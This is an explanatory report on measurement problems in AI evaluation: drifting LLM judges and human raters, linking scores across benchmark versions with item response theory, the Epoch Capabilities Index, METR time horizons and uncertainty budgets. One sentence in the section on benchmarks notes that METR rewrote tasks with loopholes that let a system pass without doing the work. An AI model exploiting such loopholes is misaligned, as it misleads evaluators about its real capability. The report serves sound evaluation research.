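Li's anchor monitor tests only whether the judge's average has moved. The Gemma upgrade that Zhang and Yang studied would barely move that average on an evenly mixed set of proposals, because the new judge's strictness on weak ones nearly offset its leniency on the rest. Li's bets would therefore grow very slowly even though the ranking had changed a lot. A change confined to one topic, such as code, would also be hard to detect, because Li pools the anchors across topics.

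The verdict "system" can also include changes in what customers ask. If they start asking harder questions, the product's scores may fall although neither the product nor the judge has changed. The anchors show no change, so Li's rule attributes the drop to the system. To tell a worse product from harder questions, the company would need to have the product answer a fixed set of questions again, scored by a judge known to be stable.

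New kinds of requests can also make an unchanged judge less accurate. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" to mean a fixed judge's loss of agreement with people as the cases it scores change. Frozen anchors can't detect this drift because they contain only the old cases.

One remedy is to collect new human labels regularly. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system in which people label about 300 new items every week, with extra weight on recently added products. Several people rate each item, and the team compares the judge's label and each rater's label with the majority label. If the judge's agreement drops too far, the team revises the judge's instructions. Regular labeling finds problems with new cases, but it doesn't show whether the judge, the items or the raters caused a drop in agreement.

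#### When the human judges change

Raters can change considerably. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed about 1.26 million votes cast on the website Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. Visitors to the site write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models, and choose the better one or vote that both are bad.

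The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1 percent over the period. Among 14 pairs that visitors judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent. Anyone who used these votes to measure quality would have concluded that the models were getting worse.

Chen and colleagues reversed Li's design by holding the systems fixed to see whether the judges had changed. They couldn't hold the prompts fixed, because visitors write their own, so harder prompts could explain some of the rise. But the rise persisted when they controlled for language, content and difficulty, and when they followed the same voters, identified by network address, over time. Rising standards are the likelier explanation, though the controls can't capture everything about a prompt.

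In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Visitors had become harder to satisfy but had not changed their minds about which model was better, so comparisons between two answers were a more stable measure than judgments of whether either was good enough.

Chen and colleagues also used the unchanged models to correct for changes in voters' standards. For each model, they estimated the monthly change in standards using only pairs without that model, then removed that change from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A company that relies on new human labels could make the same correction by mixing some old answers into each week's sample without telling the raters which ones they are.

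## Studies that link scores across changing benchmarks

A steel weight can serve a laboratory for decades, but AI benchmarks quickly stop being useful. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most saturate within years or even months of release. The best systems then score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. Questions from other benchmarks leak into the training data of new systems, which can then answer them from memory. Some benchmarks prove faulty. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests how well AI systems work on their own, has removed or rewritten tasks with confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes that let a system pass without doing the work.

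When evaluators switch to a new benchmark, they can't compare its scores directly with the old ones. If one system scored 88 percent on the old test and a later one scored 61 percent on the new test, nobody can tell which is better until someone links the tests by placing their scores on one scale. Exam boards have this problem whenever they write a new exam, and AI researchers have borrowed their method for linking scores.

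### Ability, difficulty and the logistic curve

Item response theory explains each answer by the ability of the test taker and the difficulty of the question. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, only the difference between the two matters, as Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) explains. If a system has ability θ and a question has difficulty b, the chance of a correct answer is

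P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

| Ability minus difficulty | −4 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer | 2% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |

These values form an S-shaped logistic curve on a graph. Nobody can observe ability or difficulty directly, so a program searches for the values of both that make the recorded answers most probable.

As long as the model holds, it can compare systems that answered different questions, because a given difference in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If system A is 1.1 units more able than system B, its odds are three times as high. Where B succeeds half the time, A succeeds 75 percent of the time, and where B succeeds 10 percent of the time, A succeeds 25 percent of the time.

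The curve also explains saturation. One extra unit of ability raises the chance of success by 23 percentage points for a system at the middle of the curve, but by only 1 point for a system that already succeeds 98 percent of the time. An evaluator would need about 14 times as many questions to measure the stronger system's ability equally precisely. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues name poor separation among the top models as one of the main problems with current leaderboards, along with disagreement between leaderboards.

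### Links through shared questions or shared systems

The zero of an ability scale is arbitrary because adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them, and so the predictions, unchanged. Two tests analyzed separately therefore have unrelated zeros, and evaluators can link their scores only through something the tests have in common.

For example, an old test and a harder new one might each set zero at the average difficulty of their own questions, with twenty questions appearing in both. The shared questions have an average difficulty of 0 on the old scale and −1.5 on the new one, because they are easier than the new test's average question. Since the questions are the same, the two zeros must be 1.5 units apart. The evaluator adds 1.5 to every value on the new scale to convert it to the old one, so a system with an ability of 0.5 on the new scale has an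 ability of 2.0 on the old scale.

Shared systems work the same way. If five systems take both tests and their average ability is 1.2 on the old scale and −0.3 on the new one, the evaluator again adds 1.5 to scores on the new scale. If the values are also more spread out on one scale than the other, the units differ, and the evaluator has to multiply as well as add.

A link through shared questions fails if the questions have become easier or harder since the first test, and a link through shared systems fails if the systems have changed or their provider has withdrawn them.

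### Freezing the old questions

When new questions arrive, an evaluator can re-estimate everything from all the data, but then every old score shifts a little each time. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, tested an alternative from educational testing, fixed-parameter calibration. In that field, "calibration" means estimating the properties of questions, and it involves no outside reference of known value. The method has four steps:

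1. Estimate the properties of the questions in the first data set from the answers of a group of reference models.
2. Sort the questions into groups with similar properties and keep the most typical one from each group as an anchor.
3. When a new data set arrives, estimate the properties of its questions while holding the anchors' values fixed, then choose anchors from it too.
4. Give each new system only the anchors, and use its answers to predict its score on the full set.

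Habba and colleagues model each system as having several abilities, so it can be good at mathematics and weak at law. Its chance of answering a question correctly depends on a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + d, where each θ is one of the system's abilities, each a is how heavily the question draws on that ability, and d is how easy the question is.

They tested the method on 395 models and six data sets from a public leaderboard, and on 428 models and the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. With 100 anchors per data set, the predicted scores were within 2 to 3 percentage points of the real ones on average, and the error didn't build up as they added data sets. The table shows how well the predicted ranking of models on the leaderboard data matched the real one.

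| Method | 25 anchors | 100 anchors | 200 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on random questions | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Re-estimating everything | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Fixed-parameter calibration | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Freezing the old values therefore barely reduces accuracy. The advantage over a random sample is clear with few anchors and nearly disappears with many. Anchors have to cover the whole range of difficulty. When Habba and colleagues instead picked the questions that best separated strong from weak models, the error was much larger.

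Habba and colleagues simulated the passage of time in this experiment by shuffling existing data sets and adding them one by one, so no question leaked or changed between steps. The method also needs many reference models. On the leaderboard data, it was unstable with 25 and became reliable with about 100, far more than the number of leading systems at any one time.

### One index from dozens of benchmarks

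For many benchmarks, only average scores are public, not the answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation Epoch AI, therefore treated each benchmark as if it were a single question with a difficulty D and a slope α:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. Models that took several benchmarks provide the links, so an early model and a recent one need never have taken the same test. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67).

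Epoch AI publishes a version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. Raising a model's score from 20 to 80 percent takes about 35 more index points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty level better, but over a narrower range.

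#### Fixing the zero and the unit

The formula fits equally well if someone adds the same constant to all capabilities and difficulties, or divides them all by a number and multiplies the slopes by the same number. Ho and colleagues removed this ambiguity by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

Epoch AI now fixes the scores of two models instead, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale was once fixed by the freezing and boiling points of water. Its program first computes a raw scale on which the benchmark difficulties sum to zero. Adding a hard benchmark would lower every model's raw value, but the conversion to 130 and 150 removes that shift. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, published when the index launched, called keeping these two values the "rough plan" for when new benchmarks arrive.

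The two fixed models have no uncertainty on this scale because the conversion transfers their uncertainty to the other models' scores. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a raw value of 2.0 and GPT-5 has 3.0, each raw unit equals 20 points, and a newer model with a raw value of 4.0 scores 170. If GPT-5's raw value should have been 2.9, each unit equals 22.2 points and the newer model scores 174. The effect grows with distance from the fixed points, and every model stronger than GPT-5 lies outside the range between them.

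#### Whether equal steps are equal

In November 2026 METR reported on how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the finding as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, and states the doubling in terms of the Epoch index. Changing the index's zero or unit would not affect that ratio, but the ratio does assume that a point near the top of the scale represents as much improvement as a point lower down.

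The essay *General capability* argues that nothing outside the statistical model guarantees that equal steps on the index are equal gains in capability. It compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same gain in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. Replacing the logistic curve with a different one would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. This is a fair objection to reading much into the exact ratio, but it does not affect claims about which of two models ranks higher.

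Detecting an acceleration is hard even if the scale is sound. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection program on simulated data with steady progress, it reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average.

### METR's time horizon

METR ties its scale to something outside the test, the time that a task takes a skilled person. It has professionals carry out software tasks against the clock, then has AI systems attempt the same tasks. For each system it fits the curve

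ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β × log₂(t),

where t is the human time in minutes. The system's 50 percent time horizon is the value of t at which P is one half, or 2^(α/β). With α = 4 and β = 0.8, the horizon is 32 minutes, and the system has a 69 percent chance on 16-minute tasks and a 31 percent chance on 64-minute ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe this as item response theory with human time standing in for difficulty.

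Measuring in minutes requires no arbitrary zero or unit, but how long people take on tasks is uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including this uncertainty widens the intervals around the horizons by 14 percent. A systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation.

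Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty for AI systems either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

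#### From version 1.0 to version 1.1

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its original set of 170 tasks with one of 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, leaving 102 identical in both versions. It also changed the software that runs the tests. Seven models in its comparison have a horizon on both versions.

| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
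| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

Estimates for the older models fell and those for the newer ones rose, so progress looks faster on the new version. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and accepts "this slight change in the quantity being estimated". In metrology's terms, the measurand changed, which is different from drift.

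To separate the effect of the software from that of the tasks, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old program, but on the new tasks, each of the three models tested had nearly the same horizon with either program. Most of the change between versions therefore came from the tasks and from random variation.

#### What a slope of 1.206 means

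Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public evidence behind forecasts of AI progress and used this change of version as a test case. Costa fitted a line to seven systems:

log₂(new horizon) = a + 1.206 × log₂(old horizon).

A slope of 1 would change every horizon by the same factor and leave growth rates unchanged. With a slope of 1.206, a doubling on the old scale becomes a factor of 2^1.206, or about 2.3, on the new one. The 95 percent interval for the slope, 1.021 to 1.390, corresponds to factors between 2.0 and 2.6. Joining old and new values without converting them would therefore give the wrong growth rate.

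METR's January figures give a slightly steeper slope of 1.26, probably because METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model in March, before Costa collected the data in August. According to METR (2026), the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and had less effect on earlier ones.

The slope depends heavily on the two versions of GPT-4. The other five models in the table give a slope of about 1.03 and horizons about 23 percent longer on average, which is close to a simple shift, but five models are too few to rule out a slope of 1.2. When Costa left out one system at a time, the slope stayed between 1.13 and 1.28, but if both GPT-4 models are among the seven systems, that test always keeps at least one of them.

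Both GPT-4 models also have horizons in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes with human time. In that range, a small difference in success rates can change the horizon a lot. The fall from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 may therefore reflect only a small change in measured ability, and a single factor of 2.3 may not be the right conversion for the whole scale.

#### How many shared systems a link needs

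Costa calculates that a link like this one has an 80 percent chance of detecting a slope that differs from 1 by about 25 percent. Detecting a difference of 10 percent would take about 31 shared systems. METR had measured 33 models on version 1.0, so it would have needed to rerun nearly all of them. It reran 14 at most, partly because providers had withdrawn some models and the oldest ones could not use the new software without major changes.

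The figure of 31 holds only if the additional systems are spread over the same range of horizons as the first seven. Doubling the spread improves the slope's precision as much as quadrupling the number of systems. An evaluator who can rerun only a few systems should therefore choose some very weak and some very strong ones.

The conclusion can also depend on the scale used to compare scores. Costa compared six systems on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope relating the two tests' scores was 1.31 in percentage points, 1.98 in logarithms of the score, and 0.98 in log-odds, the scale of the Rasch model. For example, if one system scores 80 percent on the old test and 60 percent on the new, and a better one scores 90 and 78, the gap between them grows from 10 to 18 percentage points but only from 0.81 to 0.86 in log-odds.

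| Scale | Difference on old test | Difference on new test | New divided by old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 18 | 1.8 |
| Logarithm of the score | 0.12 | 0.26 | 2.2 |
| Log-odds | 0.81 | 0.86 | 1.1 |

The new test appears to be harder by a constant amount when scores are in log-odds, but to spread systems out much more when they are in percentage points. Log-odds are the more natural choice for scores capped at 100 percent, but Costa points out that this alone does not make them correct. The MMLU comparison is also too small to show that the true slope is 1.

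#### The current version

Version 1.1 began to saturate within months. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to a lack of sufficiently hard tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so many of the human times for long tasks are guesses. In May, METR added a warning to its live page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

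METR published its next update on November 20, 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, AI systems designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful.

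Open-ended tasks make it harder to link scores to earlier versions. A program can check whether code runs, but people had to score the AI-designed evaluations, so the update changes some of the scoring method as well as the tasks. If a model does worse on the new set, the cause could be stricter scoring, longer tasks or tasks that need judgment. METR could separate these effects by changing one factor at a time, as it did with the software.

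### Uncertainty along a chain of links

Three changes of version need three links. If their errors are independent and each link has a standard uncertainty of u, the uncertainty of the whole chain is

√(u² + u² + u²) = √3 × u ≈ 1.73u.

With 10 percent per link, three links give about 17 percent and nine give 30 percent.

A traceability chain in metrology follows the same rule but usually has a smaller total uncertainty, because each link leads to a better standard. With uncertainties of 0.02 mg, 0.005 mg and 0.001 mg, the total is 0.0206 mg, so the upper links add almost nothing. Each link between benchmarks may be as uncertain as the last, because a newer benchmark isn't a better standard in this sense.

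The errors in a chain of benchmarks may not be independent either. If the same few systems or the same badly timed tasks are used in every link, the errors can all go in the same direction and add up to 3u. METR's version 1.1 supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit, and Costa warns against treating them as 52 independent confirmations.

Uncertainty about the slope matters most for systems whose horizons are far from those of the models used to set the link. The seven models in METR's January table have a typical old horizon of about 50 minutes. A retired model with an old horizon of 23 seconds would be seven doublings lower. If Costa's line continued that far down, the model's horizon would shrink by a factor of about 2.7 on the new version. The slope has a standard error of about 0.07, so over seven doublings, one standard error would change that estimate by a factor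 of 1.4 in either direction. METR had to keep the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in its long-term trend, so the earliest part of that trend relies on models that nobody has measured on the new tasks.

### What breaks a link

Leaked questions can make a system look more able than it is. For example, a new system of ability 0 should correctly answer half of 20 shared questions of difficulty 0. If five of the questions have leaked and the system answers those correctly 95 percent of the time, its average rises to 61 percent and the evaluator estimates its ability at 0.46.

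The error then spreads to the new test. A new question that the system answers correctly half the time should have a difficulty of 0, but the evaluator assigns it 0.46. Fixed-parameter calibration keeps that value, so a later system that takes only the new questions will also have its ability overestimated by 0.46 units, even if it has never seen the leaked ones.

An evaluator can look for leaks by re-estimating the difficulty of each shared question from the new systems' answers alone. Fifteen of the 20 questions would keep the same difficulty relative to one another, and the five leaked ones would appear much easier. This resembles using a second check weight to test whether the first has changed. The method fails if all the questions have leaked to the same degree, because the result is then identical to a rise in ability. An evaluator would need new questions of the same kind to tell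 the two apart.

Editing shared questions can also change their difficulty. METR altered 53 tasks and redefined 40 of them, so those 40 are no longer strictly the same items. Even unedited questions can become harder when the test around them changes, as happened in a US reading assessment in 1986. A new judge can also change the scores on unedited questions.

#### Scales that depend on who took the test

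Linking benchmarks through shared systems also depends on which systems are used. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their general capability predicted, and that several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

If an evaluator linked a coding test to an image test using only Claude models, their low image scores would make the image test look too hard. If those models were one unit weaker on images than on code, the image test's estimated difficulty would be one unit too high, and so would the estimated ability of every other system that took it. A link through Gemini models would err in the opposite direction. Using several abilities instead of one, as Habba and colleagues do, helps only if the shared systems have varied strengths.

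The newest benchmarks have a similar problem. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for these benchmarks are probably too high, because nearly all the models tested on them scored close to zero, where the curve is flat. Epoch AI's current method includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent. This rule ensures that every included model has some informative scores, but a benchmark may still have none.

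Even two versions of the same index may not be comparable. Anthropic uses Epoch AI's program internally on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. The overlap with the public data is too sparse to compare Anthropic's scores directly with Epoch AI's, according to the online profile *Epoch AI*.

Among other remedies, Costa recommends measuring the same panel of open-weight models on every new version. A provider cannot change or withdraw a downloaded copy. METR's log shows that METR measured several open-weight models for version 1.0, including DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, but none of the 35 in Costa's audit has a horizon on version 1.1.

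## Studies of where the variation in a score comes from

Besides linking, the questions, the judge, the prompt, the computer and chance variation between runs all add uncertainty to an AI score. Published error bars, when there are any, usually cover only one or two of these sources. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey of more than 400 papers on benchmarks, in which only 16 percent reported any statistics. Researchers have now measured many of the sources separately, so an evaluator can start to draw up an uncertainty budget for an AI score, as a laboratory does for a balance.

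### Accuracy on the test and accuracy beyond it

Suppose a model answers 70 percent of a benchmark's 200 questions correctly. The uncertainty of that figure depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two measurands, benchmark accuracy, which is how well the model does on these 200 questions, and generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all the similar questions that could have been in the benchmark.

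For example, the model might have a 95 percent chance of success on half the questions and a 45 percent chance on the other half. The variance within a question, which comes from the model's inconsistency, is then 0.1475 on average. The variance between questions is 0.25², or 0.0625. With n questions and k runs of each, the standard uncertainties are

benchmark accuracy: √(0.1475 / (n × k))

generalized accuracy: √(0.0625 / n + 0.1475 / (n × k)).

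| Runs of each of 200 questions | Benchmark accuracy (points) | Generalized accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.8 |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the variation between runs "prediction noise" and the variation from the choice of questions "data noise". An evaluator can observe prediction noise directly by rerunning the same questions. Reruns don't reveal data noise, so the evaluator has to infer it from how much results differ between questions.

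The usual error bar is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n. In the example with ten runs, it is 2.0 points, which is correct for generalized accuracy but more than twice as wide as it should be for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark itself even when there is only weak evidence that one would do better on similar questions.

Comparing two models on the same questions removes much of the data noise. If each model's generalized accuracy has an uncertainty of 2.0 points and the models answered different questions, the difference between their accuracies has an uncertainty of 2.8 points. If they answered the same questions, and one model is better by the same amount on all of them, only the prediction noise remains, and the uncertainty falls to about 1.2 points.

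#### Mixed models and 22 language models

Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. A simple version resembles the Rasch model, except that it treats question difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width. The width shows how much the result might change with another set of questions.

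One study tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, a statistical mixed model gave about the same accuracies as simple averaging but narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, some of which an evaluator can check.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels had little to do with the estimated difficulties. Mixed models can also distinguish between benchmarks with similar average scores. A group of models averaged about 83 percent both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. Their results on the table task varied less between runs of the same question, but more between questions, than their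 results on the logic task. An evaluator with money for extra tests would therefore do better to add new questions to the table task, and would gain more from reruns on the logic task.

Generalized accuracy assumes that a benchmark's questions are a random sample from some larger population. But benchmark writers choose their questions deliberately, and nobody has a list of all the "similar" questions. No statistical model removes this weakness, which is close to what metrologists call definitional uncertainty.

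### A budget for one essay score

Sunkavalli's twelve judges each scored all 977 Portuguese essays three times, which makes it possible to separate four sources of disagreement. The variances are in squared points, on the exam's scale of 0 to 1,000:

- judge, 4,048: some judges are harsher than others on all essays;
- judge by topic, 245: a judge is harsher on some essay topics than on others (Sunkavalli calls the topics "prompts");
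- judge by essay, 3,471: a judge likes a particular essay more or less than the other judges do;
- replication, 1,877: the same judge gives the same essay a different score the next time.

If an evaluator picks a judge at random and asks for one score, the standard uncertainty is √(4,048 + 245 + 3,471 + 1,877), or about 98 points. The table shows how the uncertainty budget changes with the design.

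| Design | Judge | Judge by topic | Judge by essay | Replication | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One essay, one judge, one run | 4,048 | 245 | 3,471 | 1,877 | 98 |
| One essay, one judge, three runs | 4,048 | 245 | 3,471 | 626 | 92 |
| The same, with the judge's average severity removed | 0 | 245 | 3,471 | 626 | 66 |
| One essay, three judges, one run each | 1,349 | 82 | 1,157 | 626 | 57 |
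| Average of 100 essays on one topic, one judge, one run | 4,048 | 245 | 35 | 19 | 66 |

Running one judge three times hardly reduces the uncertainty, because it lowers only the replication variance. Using three different judges takes about the same number of calls and reduces the uncertainty to 57 points. Much of the replication variance was also avoidable, because Sunkavalli ran the judges at a temperature of 0.7. A comparison with temperature 0 showed that this setting caused 38 to 100 percent of that variance, depending on the judge.

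The last row of the table matters most to anyone who averages many scores. Averaging over 100 essays nearly eliminates the effect of the judge's quirks about individual essays, but the judge's severity shifts every score by the same amount, so an uncertainty of 64 points would remain even with a million essays on every possible topic.

A judge's severity cancels out when the same judge scores both items being compared. With three runs per essay, the difference between the scores of two essays on the same topic has an uncertainty of about 91 points if the same judge scores both and 130 if different judges do.

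The judge variance is a rough estimate. The twelve judges are not a random sample, since most are older and newer versions of each other. Even if they were, the 64-point spread in severity would have an uncertainty of about 14 points.

#### Disagreement among judges is not distance from the truth

All these figures describe how far one judge's score is likely to be from the average of many judges. That average can be wrong too. Sunkavalli's twelve judges scored the essays 88 points below the human markers on average, and adding more judges like them would not remove that gap.

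Scores for individual essays are worse. Based on the errors Sunkavalli lists for each judge, the average of all twelve judges would still typically miss the human score by about 170 points. Disagreement among judges accounts for less than a quarter of a single judge's squared error. The rest comes from errors the judges share and errors in the human scores, neither of which is included in the budget above.

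### Memory, time limits and the software around the model

Tests of AI agents have more sources of variation than essay scoring, because the agent works on a computer while it solves the task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus's *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports that, in 60,000 agent runs on a set of software bugs, the score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the researchers picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0. More runs reduce this variation but not the effect of the computer's settings, which stay the same in every run.

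#### Memory

*Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (Segato, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic got scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 that did not match the public leaderboard. The benchmark has 89 tasks that an agent solves by typing commands into a terminal, and each task has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, while the leaderboard's system let it go over briefly.

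The researchers then tested six settings with the same model, tasks and surrounding software.

| Limit | Tasks that failed because of the infrastructure | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No significant change (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Extra memory up to about three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes, and most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, extra memory let agents solve the tasks in new ways. In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some agents begin by installing several large software packages. Under a tight limit, they run out of memory before they can fit the model, while an agent that writes the mathematics from scratch can succeed. A generous limit therefore changes the measurand, because solutions that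 use little memory no longer have an advantage.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose software problems need less memory. Scores on 227 problems rose by 1.54 points with five times the baseline memory.

A reader who doesn't know the memory limit behind a Terminal-Bench score can include that unknown in an uncertainty budget in the same way as the balance's drift. If the score is equally likely to lie anywhere in a 6-point range, the standard uncertainty is 6/√12, or 1.7 points. The difference between two scores from laboratories with unknown limits has a standard uncertainty of 2.4 points before any other source is counted. Segato recommends skepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless both set-ups are documented and match.

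#### Time

Time limits can have a larger effect than memory. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines how time limits interact with the harness (also called a scaffold), the software that gives a model its tools and passes its commands to the computer. With the default limits, one of two harnesses running GPT-5.4 scored 20 points lower than the other, mainly because it was slower. More time closed that gap and cut the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini from 30 points to 5. More than half of all failed attempts had run out of time.

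*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that removing both the memory and time limits raised scores on the same benchmark by about 5 to 10 points. Most of the gain came from a few tasks that repeatedly timed out.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found smaller differences between harnesses. Across three harnesses and two models, success rates on 50 tasks differed by 0 to 8 points for the same model, and only the largest gap was clearly different from zero. But tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. These differences could easily become differences in success if the test had a tight time or token limit. An evaluator who listed harness and time limit as independent sources in the uncertainty budget would therefore count some of the variation twice.

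Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since tried to remove this source of uncertainty. For version 4.0 they followed Segato's method, running the tasks with far more resources than necessary and then choosing limits that did not affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely reach. Because this changes the test, the maintainers gave it a new main version number, which means users need to rerun every agent. After a smaller version change, such as an adjustment to a judge, users can keep the agents' work and only regrade it.

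#### Tasks that change after release

An agent benchmark can also drift in the ordinary metrological sense. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, and about 12 of these had changed since release because they depended on outside software packages or websites. The researchers detect such changes by running a stored solution known to be correct, which serves as a check standard. If it fails, the task or its surroundings must have changed. This method was more dependable than asking inexpensive AI models which tasks had changed, since those models agreed poorly with one another.

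Repairing the defects changed scores by different amounts. Among 19 agents, the largest gain was more than 10 points, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy. The rankings before and after the repair had a correlation of 0.958, and no agent moved by more than three places. A benchmark's defects can therefore leave a ranking mostly intact while making the scores wrong by several points.

### Prompt wording

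None of the four variances in the essay budget covers the wording of the judge's instructions, because Sunkavalli used one main set of instructions in each language. In English, a reworded version changed the order of the judges. It also narrowed the gap between the harshest and most lenient judge on one set of essays, from 33 to 26 percent of the score range.

The best available figure for the Portuguese essays comes from a bigger change than rewording, the switch from five separate marks to one overall mark, which shifted severity by between −142 and +74 points. If an evaluator doesn't know which format produced a score and treats every value in that range as equally likely, the standard uncertainty is about 62 points. Adding it to the original uncertainty budget raises the total from 98 to 116 points. Small changes of wording probably have a smaller effect, but that can't be assumed, and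 Keller and colleagues list the sensitivity of benchmarks to prompts as an open question.

An evaluator can measure how much of the variation comes from the instructions by writing several versions of them and having the judge score the same items with each. Averaging the scores across versions reduces this variation, much as averaging across judges reduces the effect of any one judge's severity.

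### Correcting a judge with human labels

If all judges share a bias, only an outside reference can reveal it. Evaluators usually use a sample of answers that people have labeled. For a judge that marks answers as right or wrong, the sample yields two figures: sensitivity, the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity, the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the system's true accuracy is θ, the share of answers the judge accepts is

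p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

With a true accuracy of 60 percent, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the judge accepts 66 percent. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from medical screening, works backward to the true figure:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.60.

The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Because the formula divides by J, an error of one point in p becomes 1.7 points when J is 0.6 and 10 points when J is 0.1.

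#### Starting from the human labels

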